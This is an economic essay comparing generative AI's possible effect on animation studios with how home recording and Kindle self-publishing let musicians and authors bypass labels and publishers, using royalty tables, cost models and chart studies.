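# Generative AI and the bypassing of creative industries, compared with bedroom musicians and self-publishing

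## What labels, publishers and studios do, and what it means to bypass them

Record labels, book publishers and animation studios are intermediaries between creators and the public. They select, fund, produce, distribute and promote work in return for the rights or a share of the revenue. Disintermediation means that creators reach the public without such firms.

Musicians began bypassing labels in large numbers once home recording and online stores became cheap, and writers began bypassing publishers after Amazon opened its Kindle store to self-published books in 2007. Many people now expect generative AI, software that produces text, sound, pictures or video on request, to make the same thing possible in animation and illustration. How likely that is depends partly on what labels, publishers and studios did for creators.

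### Six jobs

*How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*, by the economist Joel Waldfogel (2017), describes how a label traditionally launched a record. The label found a promising artist, signed them, paid for an expensive studio and skilled staff, made a video, got the songs onto the radio, then pressed the album and shipped it to stores. Publishers and animation studios do much the same.

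| Job | Music | Books | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | A talent scout signs one band out of many | An editor buys one manuscript from an agent | A studio approves one project out of many in development |
| Financing | The label pays for studio time | The publisher pays an advance that the author lives on | The studio pays wages for years before release |
| Producing | Engineers record and mix the songs | An editor revises the text and a designer makes the cover | Artists draw or model every shot |
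| Distributing | The label ships discs and delivers files to streaming services | The publisher prints copies and sends them to bookstores | A distributor negotiates with movie theaters |
| Promoting | The label secures airplay | The publisher sends copies to critics | The studio pays for trailers and posters |
| Administering rights | The label licenses a song to an advertiser | The publisher licenses a translation | The studio licenses a character to a toymaker |

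One firm doesn't have to do all six jobs. In *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, the economist Richard Caves (2006) separates "pickers", small firms that find and nurture talent, from "promoters", large firms that owe their size to economies of scale in distribution and advertising. A creator can therefore bypass one kind and still use the other. A creator who bypasses both still has to do the jobs or find someone else to do them.

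A court case shows how book publishers combine selection and finance. In 2022 a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia blocked Penguin Random House, the largest American publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. The opinion, *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022), describes how editors estimate a manuscript's profit and loss. They guess its sales from comparable titles, then weigh the expected price against production and marketing costs. This estimate helps them set the advance, a payment against future royalties that the author keeps even if the book sells poorly. Most authors never earn more than the advance. The head of Hachette testified that about half of its books earn theirs back, while the agent Ayesha Pande put the figure at 20 percent for the agency's authors.

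The publisher bears the loss when a book sells badly. Record contracts shift some of the burden to the musician. Caves notes that a pop musician's advance also has to cover the cost of recording the master tape. A musician whose album sells therefore repays the studio bill out of royalties.

### Why financing is a gamble

Most books lose money despite these estimates. According to Caves, this is because what buyers will pay for a creative work stays highly uncertain until the firm has spent all the money and shown them the finished product. Hollywood's slogan for this, from the screenwriter William Goldman, is "nobody knows anything". The losses come from a combination of demand that is hard to predict and costs that are sunk. A studio that abandons a half-finished cartoon, for example, cannot recover the wages it has paid.

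Forecasting is still worthwhile because even a slightly better chance of telling a hit from a failure can be very profitable. Firms also limit how much they risk at each step. A film producer may pay a writer a fraction of a script's price for six months to investigate the project before deciding whether to buy the script. Producers can drop some bad ideas early this way, but they still can't know how the public will receive the finished film.

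By either of two estimates, a typical release loses money and a few hits pay for the rest. According to evidence in the Penguin Random House case, 35 of every 100 books turn a profit, and the top 4 percent of those, or one or two of every 100 books, bring in 60 percent of the profit. Waldfogel gives a lower figure for creative products generally, with 5 to 10 percent earning back their costs. The two figures measure different things, and the first comes from a publisher's own presentation about its industry.

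A firm can live with such odds by holding many works at once. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of success and the outcomes are independent. Somebody with a single work fails 90 percent of the time. With 20 works the chance that all of them fail is about 12 percent, and with 50 it is about half of one percent. A novelist who finishes a book a year needs two decades to make the 20 bets that a publisher makes in a season. (Caves doubts, though, that fear of risk explains why large entertainment companies spread into several industries at once. Pooling tells us how a firm survives its failures, which is a narrower point.)

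### The accounting

Waldfogel reduces the decision to a threshold: a firm backs a project if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. For comparing industries it helps to split the cost into three parts. Call the cost of producing a finished work F, the cost of delivering it to buyers D, and the cost of getting it noticed M. A creator who expects the work to bring in revenue R, and who keeps a share s of it, can go ahead when

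sR ≥ F + D + M

An intermediary advances F, D and M and takes the share 1 − s. The creator pays none of these costs but keeps a much smaller share, s, than they would without an intermediary.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. A graphic novelist expects buyers to spend $40,000 on a book. Making it costs $12,000, distributing it $5,000 and promoting it $4,000, for a total of $21,000. A publisher offers a royalty of 15 percent, the top hardcover rate in the court's record. The store keeps 30 percent whether the publisher or the novelist supplies the book.

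| Route | Author receives | Author pays | Author's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the publisher | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Alone, at the old costs | $28,000 | $21,000 | $7,000 |
| Alone, with F at $2,000 and D at zero | $28,000 | $6,000 | $22,000 |

The publisher takes $34,000, gives $12,000 of it to the store, pays the $21,000 in costs and keeps $1,000. An author who goes alone at the old costs would make $1,000 more on average than under the deal, but would also take on the risk. If the $40,000 is the average of a one-in-ten chance of $400,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing, the author would lose the whole $21,000 nine times out of ten. Hardly anyone would accept that risk for an extra $1,000.

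With cheaper production and distribution, the author now risks $6,000, and the smallest expected revenue that makes going alone worthwhile drops from $30,000 to about $8,600. Projects that no publisher would have taken on become possible. Promotion costs the same as before and now makes up two-thirds of the total.

Waldfogel, an economist, cites an industry estimate of $1 million to bring a new artist's album to market in the traditional way, and a cost of about $10 to put a song on iTunes. The first figure includes recording and promotion, but the second covers only distribution, so comparing them overstates how much cheaper a successful release became. Waldfogel notes that promotion "remains a challenge". In a 2017 American Economic Association interview, *Are we in a "golden age" for entertainment?*, Waldfogel said Taylor Swift would not want an independent label, because a star needs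 a firm powerful enough to get a record into Walmart and onto television. The media analyst Doug Shapiro writes in *AI Use Cases in Hollywood* that promoting a big film and making the physical prints for theaters can together easily cost as much as producing it, or more.

### The analogy as its proponents state it

The case for AI animation is that it could lower F, which is still the main barrier for animators. Online video has already lowered D for them, as digital stores did for musicians. *Loving Vincent*, a feature film built from oil paintings, took 125 artists and 65,000 painted frames, according to TechRadar's *Move over, Disney*. If a generator brings F down to roughly the price of a microphone and recording software, animators should be able to do what bedroom musicians did, and the public should get films that no studio would have paid for.

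Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, made a long historical version of the argument in "The AI Unbundling" in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that an idea passes through five stages: creation, substantiation (giving the idea finished form), duplication, distribution and consumption. Writing let people take in an idea without hearing its author speak. The printing press then made duplication cheap, and the internet did the same for distribution. Creation and substantiation were still joined, because a person with an idea for a picture also had to be able to draw it. Thompson expected AI to separate the two. By 2025, when he returned to the argument in Stratechery's *Content and Community*, he considered this done, because a chatbot would substantiate anything on command.

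In *Reviewing Stratechery*, an early objection posted on a small blog, singulariti showed an AI-made picture of a whale that was "not exactly what I had in mind" and argued that only someone who both imagines and makes the work can fully realize a vision. Some of that objection was about the crude tools of the time, and better control answers it. The rest is harder to dismiss, because many artists find out what they want by drawing it.

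During the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, Shapiro wrote that the disruption of film and television, which had changed distribution over the previous decade, would reach creation in the next. The median big-budget film cost about $200 million to produce. Some 15 to 20 percent went to the producers, directors, writers and cast, half to the crew and physical production, and 25 to 30 percent to post-production, which is mostly visual effects. Labor made up about two-thirds of the total. Shapiro forecast that everything except the leading talent might in time cost roughly as much as the computing. These percentages come from live-action budgets and do not carry over to cartoons, but they show that a fall in F on this scale mostly means paying fewer people. Shapiro's later essay, *Fear and Loathing (and Hype and Reality) in Los Angeles*, adds that the tools will "democratize" video with high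 production values and so strengthen the independent creators who were already drawing viewers away from Hollywood.

Recent claims about the savings are bolder. Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the AI effects tool Flow Studio, told Ian Dean (2026), in *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*, that the technology can cut production costs by 95 percent and open doors to new filmmakers. Todorovic sells the tool, so the number is best read as a sales claim. Even if it is accurate, a $200 million film would still cost $10 million, far more than a bedroom filmmaker could afford. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, who had no product to sell, wrote in *AI didn't ruin these films. It made them possible* (2026) that she went to an AI film festival expecting slop and was surprised by how human the films were.

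A 2023 TechRadar article made an explicit and more defensible comparison with self-publishing. It predicted that niche audiences would support small series that would otherwise not exist, each made by a couple of people with an idea. It did not predict that amateurs would rival Disney or Pixar.

### Capturing a performance and supplying one

Home studios made it cheap to record a performance, but the singer still has to sing. Self-publishing left even more in place, since the author still wrote the book and the Kindle store changed how it reached readers. A video generator, by contrast, supplies the performance itself. When someone types a request for a woman crossing a bridge in the rain, the software provides the drawing and the movement, and perhaps the voice as well.

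Shapiro sorts AI film tools into two groups that fall on either side of this line. One group automates tedious work, such as cutting a figure out of its background frame by frame. The other creates synthetic people, sets and voices in place of real ones. Tools in the first group resemble a home studio fairly closely, but the comparison is weaker for the second.

Cheap recording left good singers as scarce as before, and a listener who wanted a particular voice had to go to that singer. But if software supplies the performance, every subscriber and studio can use the same software, and R may fall along with F.

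A real case can mix human performance with AI generation, as a 2023 short film did. The Corridor Crew, a YouTube channel run by a visual effects studio, filmed its actors on a phone against a green screen, then turned the footage into animation with an AI model trained on the style of an existing anime film, *Vampire Hunter D: Bloodlust*. When the group suggested that the method could democratize animation, Samuel Deats, director of Netflix's *Castlevania* series, publicly disagreed.

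Proponents reply that directing is a performance too. Film directors do not usually draw or act, yet people call the film theirs. Ian Dean (2026) reports in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* that Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone, with 3,229 AI generations over 242 hours. That is one attempt every four and a half minutes, and he presumably rejected most of them, which takes judgment. Home studios never only recorded performances either, since a drum machine does the work of a drummer. It is still unclear whether choosing among a machine's attempts is enough of a performance for audiences to seek out and pay for.

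Two terms help distinguish how much of the work the tools do. A work is AI-generated if a model mainly produced its text, sound or images, and AI-assisted if a person made the substance and used a model for parts of it. *Catacombs* has AI-generated images. *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short by the former Pixar artist Connie He and researchers at Google DeepMind, is closer to AI-assisted. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made 'Dear Upstairs Neighbors'* credits He with the story and storyboards and the production designer Yingzong Xin with the main character. Effort does not determine which term applies. In *How I Created a Self-Directed Animated Short*, Adam Spencer reports spending about nine months on two minutes of AI-assisted film, but a film with mostly AI-generated images could take just as long.

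## How home recording and self-publishing worked around labels and publishers

Musicians who wanted to do without a label needed cheaper ways to record music and get it into stores. Cheap recording came about twenty years before cheap distribution.

### Recording at home

In 1973 the British magazine *Melody Maker* printed advice on building a home studio, but only star performers could afford the equipment, according to *Locating Project Studios and Studio Projects* (Slater, 2016). In 1979 the Japanese company TEAC launched the 144 Portastudio, which recorded four tracks on an ordinary cassette. A musician could record a guitar on one track, then sing onto another while the guitar played back. They could then combine both on a third track and reuse the first two for more instruments. The machine cost $899 and weighed about 9 kilograms, according to *The Legendary 144 Portastudio Multitrack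 (MTR) Cassette Recorder*, a history published by TEAC's audio brand, TASCAM. It replaced the studio's tape machine and mixing desk, and for simple music it also replaced the engineer who ran them.

Bruce Springsteen recorded *Nebraska* (1982) at home on a Portastudio with two microphones. According to *Mix*, a magazine for recording engineers, he intended the tapes as demos but liked their feel and released them in place of studio versions. He was under contract to Columbia throughout, so home recording let him bypass the studio but not the label.

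MIDI, a standard that instrument makers introduced in 1983, let one keyboard or computer control instruments from different manufacturers. It transmits which note to play, when and how hard, and the receiving instrument produces the sound. A musician could therefore fix a wrong note without replaying the passage, and one person could build an arrangement that used to need a band.

By 2004 a home computer could do the work of all this equipment. That January Apple (2004) introduced GarageBand, a recording program that came free with every new Mac and cost other Mac owners $49 as part of a package. It recorded voices and guitars, mixed the tracks and included more than 50 software instruments that users could play with a MIDI keyboard. In 2020 the singer ElyOtto reportedly used GarageBand to record and mix "SugarCrash!", an 80-second song that reached number 82 on Spotify's American chart.

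Researchers disagree about how far the cost of making a record fell. IFPI, the record labels' trade body, put the recording bill for a typical new pop act at $200,000 in 2010. In *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, Waldfogel (2015) cites that figure and writes that a few hundred dollars' worth of software can now replace the studio time. The legal scholars Pager and Priest, who interviewed recording professionals, found that a commercially competitive album still typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. They argue that digital tools haven't changed that cost much.

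The figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of records. A few hundred dollars buys a recording, while tens of thousands pay for the people who make it sound like the other songs on the chart. The minimum cost of a recording fell enormously, far more than the cost of a competitive one. IFPI also had a reason to show how much its members invest, so $200,000 may overstate what a record needed even in 2010.

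In *The Software Slump?* (2009), the geographer Andrew Leyshon linked a wave of closures and layoffs at professional studios to affordable digital equipment, which let people make recordings that once required a studio's rooms and skills. Olympic, Townhouse and Eden, all well-known London studios, had closed. Britain had about 300 economically significant studios, 200 of them in London, according to *The day the music died* (2009), a University of Nottingham press release on Leyshon's research. Leyshon also blamed the labels for cutting the budgets that large studios depended on, according to the summary of his argument in *Running a studio's a silly business*.

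Leyshon expected the closures to continue. At least in London they later leveled off: London Datastore's *Music recording studios* lists 111 studios in the city in 2018 and 116 in 2022, after 18 closed and 24 opened. (The earlier figure of 200 may rest on a different definition, so the two counts don't measure the decline between them.)

Slater's own group, Middlewood Sessions, suggests why studios survive. The group began in a spare bedroom in Sheffield in 2004, aiming to combine jazz and orchestral sounds with dance rhythms, but the bedroom could not accommodate a seven-piece string section. They recorded drums and strings in a professional studio twice, in 2007 and 2008, and set up a temporary studio in a grain loft three times in 2009. Two small labels released singles before the album appeared in February 2012, nearly eight years after the project began. Cheap equipment reduced the group's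 costs, but they still needed good players and a great deal of time.

### From the bedroom to the streaming service

Distribution held musicians back for longer. Most hit records sold for only a short time, so stores nationwide had to restock at once. Waldfogel explains that this favored large organizations that could stock and ship hundreds of thousands of discs on short notice. A band with a finished recording could sell copies at concerts but had little chance of getting them into a national chain.

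CD Baby, which the musician Derek Sivers founded in 1998, sold discs online that musicians mailed in. After Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, CD Baby began delivering digital files too. TuneCore followed a few years later and charged a flat fee instead of a commission. DistroKid, which opened in 2013, charges a yearly subscription for unlimited uploads. These companies replaced the pressing plant, the warehouse and the label's sales staff. They also collect the money from sales and pass it on to the musicians, but they don't usually choose the music, pay for the recording or promote it.

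Jack Rutter, who performs as Ritt Momney, took this route. Pager and Priest report that he appears to have recorded his cover of Corinne Bailey Rae's 2006 hit "Put Your Records On" alone, singing over electronic music and a programmed beat, and released it without a label. In 2020 TikTok users began using it as the backing for a make-up challenge, and by October it was number 28 on Spotify's American chart. Rutter then signed with Columbia.

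Spotify divides a pool of revenue among rights holders according to their share of the listening, so it has no fixed price per stream. The average is $0.003 to $0.005, according to Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026). At $0.004, a million streams bring in $4,000. The artist's share depends on the contract. The table assumes a 20 percent royalty at a major label and, at an independent label, the 50 percent that The Verge Today's *Spotify 11 billion in royalties* (2026) describes as typical or slightly low.

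| Arrangement | Artist's share of $4,000 | Who paid for recording and promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-released, yearly subscription of about $25 | $3,975 | The artist |
| Self-released, 9 percent commission | $3,640, less a fee per release | The artist |
| Independent label at 50 percent | $2,000 | Mostly the label |
| Major label at 20 percent | $800, credited against the advance | The label |

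A self-released artist earns about five times as much per stream as an artist on a major label. The signed artist may not receive even the $800 for a long time, because royalties first go toward repaying the advance.

IFPI's 2010 figures for a typical new pop act give an idea of how long. Besides the $200,000 for recording, the label paid an advance of $200,000, another $300,000 for marketing and $300,000 for videos and tour support, or $1 million in all. Suppose the label recoups only the advance and the recording costs. At $800 per million streams, the artist's account clears after 500 million streams. Until then the label collects the full $4,000 per million, so it has recovered its whole million dollars after 250 million streams, while the artist still owes $200,000 on paper. (The example ignores income from discs, downloads and licensing.)

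Signing can still be a good bargain, because the signed artist received $200,000 at the start and keeps it if the record fails. A self-released artist needs 50 million streams to earn as much, and has to pay for recording and promotion out of that money. Neither route provides a living from a song that stops at a million streams. Self-releasing pays best for an artist with a sizable audience and low costs, or for one who would never have been offered a contract.

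Even famous home recordings usually had a label behind them. Billie Eilish and her brother Finneas O'Connell made most of her 2019 first album in his bedroom in Los Angeles. By then she had been with Interscope, part of the largest record company in the world, for more than two years. A professional engineer mixed the songs, and Interscope distributed and promoted them. Justin Vernon, who records as Bon Iver, relied even less on a studio, working for three months in a cabin in Wisconsin. Ashworth (2009) reports that his next release sold more than 82,000 copies in the United States, nearly three-quarters of them as downloads, and that he also earned money from licensing and concerts. That income supported a small label, a crew and a manager as well as the musicians.

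Much of the apparent bypassing of labels was a shift from large labels to small ones. Waldfogel found that independent labels' share of the artists on the Billboard 200, the main American album chart, rose from 13 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2010. An independent such as Matador could profit from an album after about 25,000 sales, while a major label might need half a million. Arcade Fire, a band on the independent label Merge, won the 2011 Grammy for best album with *The Suburbs*, though the band's songs never reached Billboard's weekly list of the 75 most played on the radio. Only 3 percent of the roughly 200,000 American albums from 1980 to 2010 in Waldfogel's data were identifiably self-released. The true share was probably higher, since Waldfogel could not classify the label for half of the albums.

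Leyshon observed that labels had changed too, largely leaving the search for new talent to management companies, which developed artists and then looked for a record contract. YouTube made such searches easier. The manager Scooter Braun came across Justin Bieber's home videos there in 2008, and Bieber soon had a contract with Island Records. Both Bieber and Rutter attracted label interest by first reaching the public on their own.

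### Machines that replaced players

A Portastudio recorded what someone played. Drum machines, synthesizers and samplers could stand in for musicians, which makes them the closest musical precedent for generative AI. A drum machine repeats a programmed beat. A synthesizer creates sound electronically and can imitate strings or brass. A sampler stores a recording, such as a violin note, and plays it back at the pitch of the key pressed.

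The first digital samplers were too expensive for most bedroom musicians. The Fairlight CMI of 1979 and the Emulator of 1981 had list prices in the tens of thousands of dollars, according to Lavengood (2022), in *The Yamaha DX7 in Synthesizer History*. Kate Bush and Duran Duran used them. In 2004, Apple's GarageBand included more than 1,000 loops, short passages recorded by professional musicians that anyone could arrange into a song. Apple sold 2,000 more for $99, and its chief executive, Steve Jobs, compared the program to having "a studio of professional musicians" at one's fingertips. Today a singer can buy a backing track from an online marketplace, usually with all the instruments in place and only a vocal to add, as Pager and Priest note.

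Long before synthesizers, musicians' unions fought the replacement of live playing by recorded film sound. Silent films had given cinema orchestras steady work, and sound films quickly put most of those players out of a job. Union campaigns in Britain and the United States did not bring the orchestras back. In Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?*, the historians Martin Cloonan and John Williamson write that membership of the British Musicians' Union fell from around 20,000 to under 7,000 in the late 1920s and early 1930s. American musicians bought newspaper advertisements against the change. In one, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, they complained that 300 players in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theaters.

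The best-known protest against synthesizers came in May 1982. Barry Manilow had toured Britain with synthesizers in place of an orchestra, which infuriated musicians who might have expected the work. MusicRadar's *The day the loony Musicians' Union tried to kill the synthesiser* describes the whole union voting for a ban on synthesizers, but Mixdown's *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (2022) traces the motion to a meeting of the Central London Branch. Cloonan and Williamson, who wrote a history of the union, say that people often wrongly accuse it of trying to ban new technology. After it lost its fight against sound films, it usually tried to get more work out of new machines or to limit the damage.

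John Morton, the union's general secretary, explained the policy in One Two Testing's interview *Overtones* (1985). He had no quarrel with bands that used synthesizers on their own music. Asked about someone who creates a string quartet on a Fairlight instead of using four players, he said nobody had ever objected to that. But an arranger who hired two string players and filled in the rest with a synthesizer to avoid paying a full section could expect trouble. Morton said that if a job was worth ten people, ten people ought to be working on it. The magazine's reporter noted that the union didn't seem to have written this distinction down anywhere.

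The distinction is still useful because the same machine has different effects depending on who uses it. A songwriter who could never have paid a string section takes no work from one by using a synthesizer, and the public gets a song it would not otherwise have had. When a producer who used to hire string players replaces them with a synthesizer, the producer saves money and the players lose their jobs. The producer or label is still in charge in this second case, so no intermediary has been bypassed.

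Evidence of lost work is patchy but consistent. Local 802 AFM, the New York branch of the American musicians' union, found 40 percent fewer players listed on recording contracts in a survey covering 1983 and 1984. The survey period was too short to separate the effect of the new machines from other causes, and the count left out players who worked without a union contract. Theaters openly replaced musicians with synthesizers. In 1991, the Los Angeles Times article *Strike Out the Band?* described a musical in Long Beach that used synthesizers as its band and a New York show that used them in place of its string section.

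Morton thought drummers would gradually become drum machine programmers. Some players could make that change, but a programmed beat can be used on any number of records without a drummer turning up for each session. Morton added that jazz clubs would still want a real drummer.

The precedent is weaker in one respect, because each machine took over only part of the music. Somebody still had to write the song, choose the sounds and fit them together, whereas a generative model can supply the melody, words, singing and all the instruments from one request. Loops and samples also began with a particular musician playing, so Apple could pay its loop players for a known contribution. It is much harder to say whose playing went into a generative model's output.

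### Publishing on the Kindle

Writers had never needed expensive equipment, so their obstacle was getting copies to readers. Before e-books, writers who self-published usually paid a printer for a batch of copies and then asked bookstores to stock them.

Amazon removed both steps. A writer uploads a file to Kindle Direct Publishing and sets a price, and the book normally goes on sale within three days. Amazon also prints paperbacks as customers order them, so nobody has to guess how many to print.

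In the United States, a writer who publishes an e-book through Amazon can receive 70 percent of the price, after a small deduction for delivering the file, if the price is between $2.99 and $9.99. Outside that range the writer gets 35 percent. Raising the price from $1.99 to $2.99 therefore increases the writer's royalty from about 70 cents a copy to about $2. At $9.99 the writer makes almost $7 a copy, and a book would have to cost nearly $20 to make as much at the lower rate. Writers can set any price, but the two rates give them a strong reason to stay in the range Amazon prefers.

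Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that Amazon started in 2014, instead pays writers by the page. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to read as much as they like from the books that writers have enrolled. Each month Amazon announces a fund and divides it by the number of pages subscribers read. The rate in recent years has usually been a little under half a cent per page. As on Spotify, writers share a pool, so each page earns less if reading grows faster than the pool. A writer who enrolls an e-book must sell it only through Amazon for 90 days at a time.

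The next table compares these payments with those under a publisher's contract. It assumes a one-megabyte file and a rate of 0.45 cents per page. The publisher's royalties are the usual 25 percent of what the publisher receives from the store for e-books, and the top rate of 15 percent for hardcovers.

| How the reader gets the book | Price | Author receives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published e-book, higher band | $4.99 | $3.39 |
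| Self-published e-book, lower band | $0.99 | $0.35 |
| Kindle Unlimited, all 350 pages read | Subscription | $1.58 |
| Kindle Unlimited, reader stops at page 50 | Subscription | $0.23 |
| Publisher's e-book | $12.99 | $2.27 |
| Publisher's hardcover | $28.00 | $4.20 |

A self-published author can charge less than half the publisher's price for an e-book and still earn about 50 percent more per copy. The lower price helps unknown writers, because readers are more willing to risk $4.99 than $12.99 on a new name. But self-published authors get no advance. To match a publisher's advance of $10,000, they would have to sell about 2,950 copies at $4.99, and more than that to pay for editing and a cover. Authors with publishers can also expect bookstores to carry their books, which few self-published authors manage.

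Some books that publishers had missed or never seen soon sold well. *Storming the gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015) reports that self-published works first appeared on bestseller lists in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of both listings and estimated unit sales, and almost a third of the total in romance. Because no complete e-book sales figures existed, the two economists combined bestseller lists with sales data for printed books and their own estimates for e-books. They also counted books that began as self-published but had a publisher by the time they became bestsellers, so the figures overstate how many books succeeded through self-publishing alone.

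Self-publishing suited romance particularly well. Romance readers get through many books, often in long series, so a writer who publishes several short novels a year can keep them coming back. Low prices also matter more to people who read that much. A tenth of all bestsellers was a large share for self-publishing, which had hardly existed as a route six years earlier, but the figure for romance is a poor guide to what biographers or historians could expect.

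*The Martian* is the standard example of a self-published book that moved to a major publisher. Andy Weir posted the novel free on his personal website, chapter by chapter. Readers asked for a Kindle version, so he put one on Amazon for 99 cents, the lowest price it allowed. It sold well enough to attract Crown, a division of Random House, which bought the book in 2013 and published it in print in 2014, adding bookstore sales and publicity. A film with Matt Damon came out in 2015.

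Hugh Howey was already earning a good income from his self-published *Wool* series when publishers approached him, so he could afford to turn them down. In 2012 he sold Simon & Schuster only the print rights and kept the e-book rights, because self-publishing paid a much higher royalty on e-books. Publishers rarely agree to split the rights this way.

Most authors can't turn down a publisher as comfortably as Howey, but the option of self-publishing appears to have helped them too. *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas* (Peukert and Reimers, 2018) studied more than 90,000 deals in which authors licensed books to publishers. It compared how terms changed over time across types of book, since self-publishing did not become equally attractive for all of them at once. Authors obtained more favorable deals, as one would expect if they could now turn publishers down.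 The fees also came to match later demand more closely. The option to bypass intermediaries can therefore benefit creators who never use it, so a count of self-published books misses some of its effect.

### Musicians' shares and incomes in 2026

Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025. About half went to what Spotify (2026) calls "independent artists and labels". This category combines self-released musicians with everyone on an independent label, and may also include background music from production libraries, so the figure doesn't prove that musicians no longer need labels, as some readers believe. According to The Verge Today, a Spotify spokesman told The Verge that the company had no more detailed breakdown, so outsiders can't tell from this figure how much of the $5.5 billion went to artists with no label.

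According to Spotify, more than a third of the artists who generated at least $10,000 there in 2025 either released their own music or had started out that way. This is better evidence than the figure of one half, but it includes artists who have since signed. Ritt Momney would be included if the songs earned enough. The figure is also a share of artists, not of money, so an artist who generates $10,000 counts as much as one who generates $10 million.

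Home-produced songs rarely reach the top of the charts. Pager and Priest sampled American charts between 2020 and 2023 and looked up who had recorded each song. Of 766 different songs in the top 200, about 1 percent were plausibly made without professional help. In the top 20, the only candidate was Oliver Anthony's "Rich Men North of Richmond", which he recorded with a guitar and one microphone. The average song in the sample had 5.5 recording professionals besides the artist.

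This test is strict, and it measures home production, not self-release. Pager and Priest excluded artists who recorded their own songs but had worked as professionals before. Adding those eight cases would roughly double the share, to about 2 percent. A song that O'Connell produced for Eilish in a bedroom would also count as professional, because he had produced other singers by 2020. Many self-released songs did reach the charts, but nearly always after the artist had hired help, which suggests that musicians can do without a label more easily than without an engineer.

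The chart results don't prove that professional sound causes success, because artists who expect a hit have more reason to pay for an engineer, and those who already have fans can better afford one. Pager and Priest's sample also leaves out the many musicians who earn some money but never reach a top 200 chart.

According to Spotify, its 100,000th-highest-earning artist generated more than $7,300 in 2025, up from about $350 in 2015. At $0.004 per stream, $7,300 takes about 1.8 million streams. Some of the rise came from Spotify's own substantial growth over those ten years. These figures are royalties before anyone takes a cut. A self-released artist would keep almost all of the $7,300, while one with a 20 percent label royalty would be credited with $1,460.

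| Royalties generated on Spotify in 2025 | Number of artists |
|---|---|
| More than $10 million | 80 |
| More than $1 million | More than 1,500 |
| At least $100,000 | More than 13,800 |
| More than $7,300 | About 100,000 |

Nearly all other musicians earn less than this from Spotify, and most earn next to nothing. Around 80 percent of artists there have fewer than 50 monthly listeners, as Pager and Priest note, and musicians upload about 120,000 new tracks to streaming services every day. Since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. Most audiences are so small that as much as 86 percent of the music on the service lost its royalties as a result, according to Relix. Those musicians lost hardly any income, because 1,000 streams are worth only about $4.

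In a rich country, $7,300 a year is too little to live on, and an artist has to outrank almost everyone else on Spotify to earn it. Musicians also earn money from other services, concerts and merchandise. The journalist Carrie Marshall argues in TechRadar's *20 years ago this industry was fighting for survival* that paying by audience share sends most of the money to stars such as Bad Bunny and leaves small artists with little or nothing.

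### The count of self-published books

American self-publishing has grown even faster in volume. Bowker, which issues ISBNs (the identifying numbers on books) in the United States, recorded more than a million self-published ISBNs in a year for the first time in 2017, according to Publishers Weekly's *Self-Publishing Is Thriving, According to Bowker Report* (2023). Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026) has the latest counts.

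| Year | Self-published | Traditionally published |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,459,367 | 584,283 |
| 2023 | 2,637,565 | 563,019 |
| 2024 | 2,545,885 | 602,428 |
| 2025 | 3,529,980 | 642,242 |

Self-published books made up about 85 percent of the 2025 total. Nearly all the growth in their number since 2022 came in 2025, when it rose 38.7 percent after a small fall. Bowker's Andrew Kovacs attributes this mainly to services that now offer authors everything a publisher does at comparable quality. Kovacs also mentions new tools that help people write, and AI-generated books may well account for part of the increase.

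The totals are inexact. Each format needs its own ISBN, so a novel published as a hardcover, a paperback and an e-book can count three times. But Holloway notes in *US Book Output Tops 4 Million Driven by Self-Publishing*, written for the Alliance of Independent Authors, that Amazon doesn't require an ISBN for an e-book, so many self-published titles are never counted. Some of the books counted also aren't the sort that a publisher might have turned down. Games and activities, a category that can include puzzle books, had 354,684 entries, more than juvenile fiction.

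Large publishers still supplied the vast majority of the top print bestsellers in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose Slightly in 2025*. The bestselling book from an independent publisher, Navessa Allen's *Lights Out*, sold more than 595,000 copies, while Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory* sold 2.8 million. A list of printed books understates the sales of self-published authors, who mostly sell e-books. Amazon announces the size of the Kindle Unlimited fund every month but, unlike Spotify, doesn't publish a table showing how many people earn each amount, so the typical income of a self-published author is harder to establish than that of a self-released musician. But with 3.5 million new entries in a year, the average new book can't have many buyers.

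## Why more releases can mean better ones

The public may still benefit from millions of books with few buyers, because people look for the best ones and ignore most of the rest. If nobody can tell in advance which books will be good, more attempts should produce more good ones, even when the typical attempt is poor.

### Two kinds of long tail

A bookstore may stock 50,000 titles, while an online store can list a million. The extra titles each sell few copies, but together they serve many unusual tastes. This benefit of unlimited shelf space is the ordinary long tail. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that it was worth about $1 billion to American book buyers in 2000.

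Those books already existed, and the online store only made them easier to buy. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, look instead at works that nobody would have released at the old costs. Their account starts with an investor, who may be a label or the artist, guessing how much revenue a song will bring in. The guess, y′, is the true revenue y plus an error v:

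y′ = y + v

The song comes out if the guess exceeds the cost of bringing it to market, T = F + D + M. When digital recording and distribution lower this cost to T′, songs with guesses between T′ and T also come out.

If investors never made mistakes, each of these additional songs would earn less than the least successful song released at the old cost. Listeners would gain about as much as they do when stores have room to stock more songs. But investors make large mistakes, so a song that seemed likely to earn $500 may earn $50,000. The additional songs end up throughout the sales rankings, and some become hits. The random long tail is the value that more releases create because success is hard to predict. It would be greatest if investors could predict nothing, since the additional songs would then be as good on average as the old ones.

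### What it was worth in music

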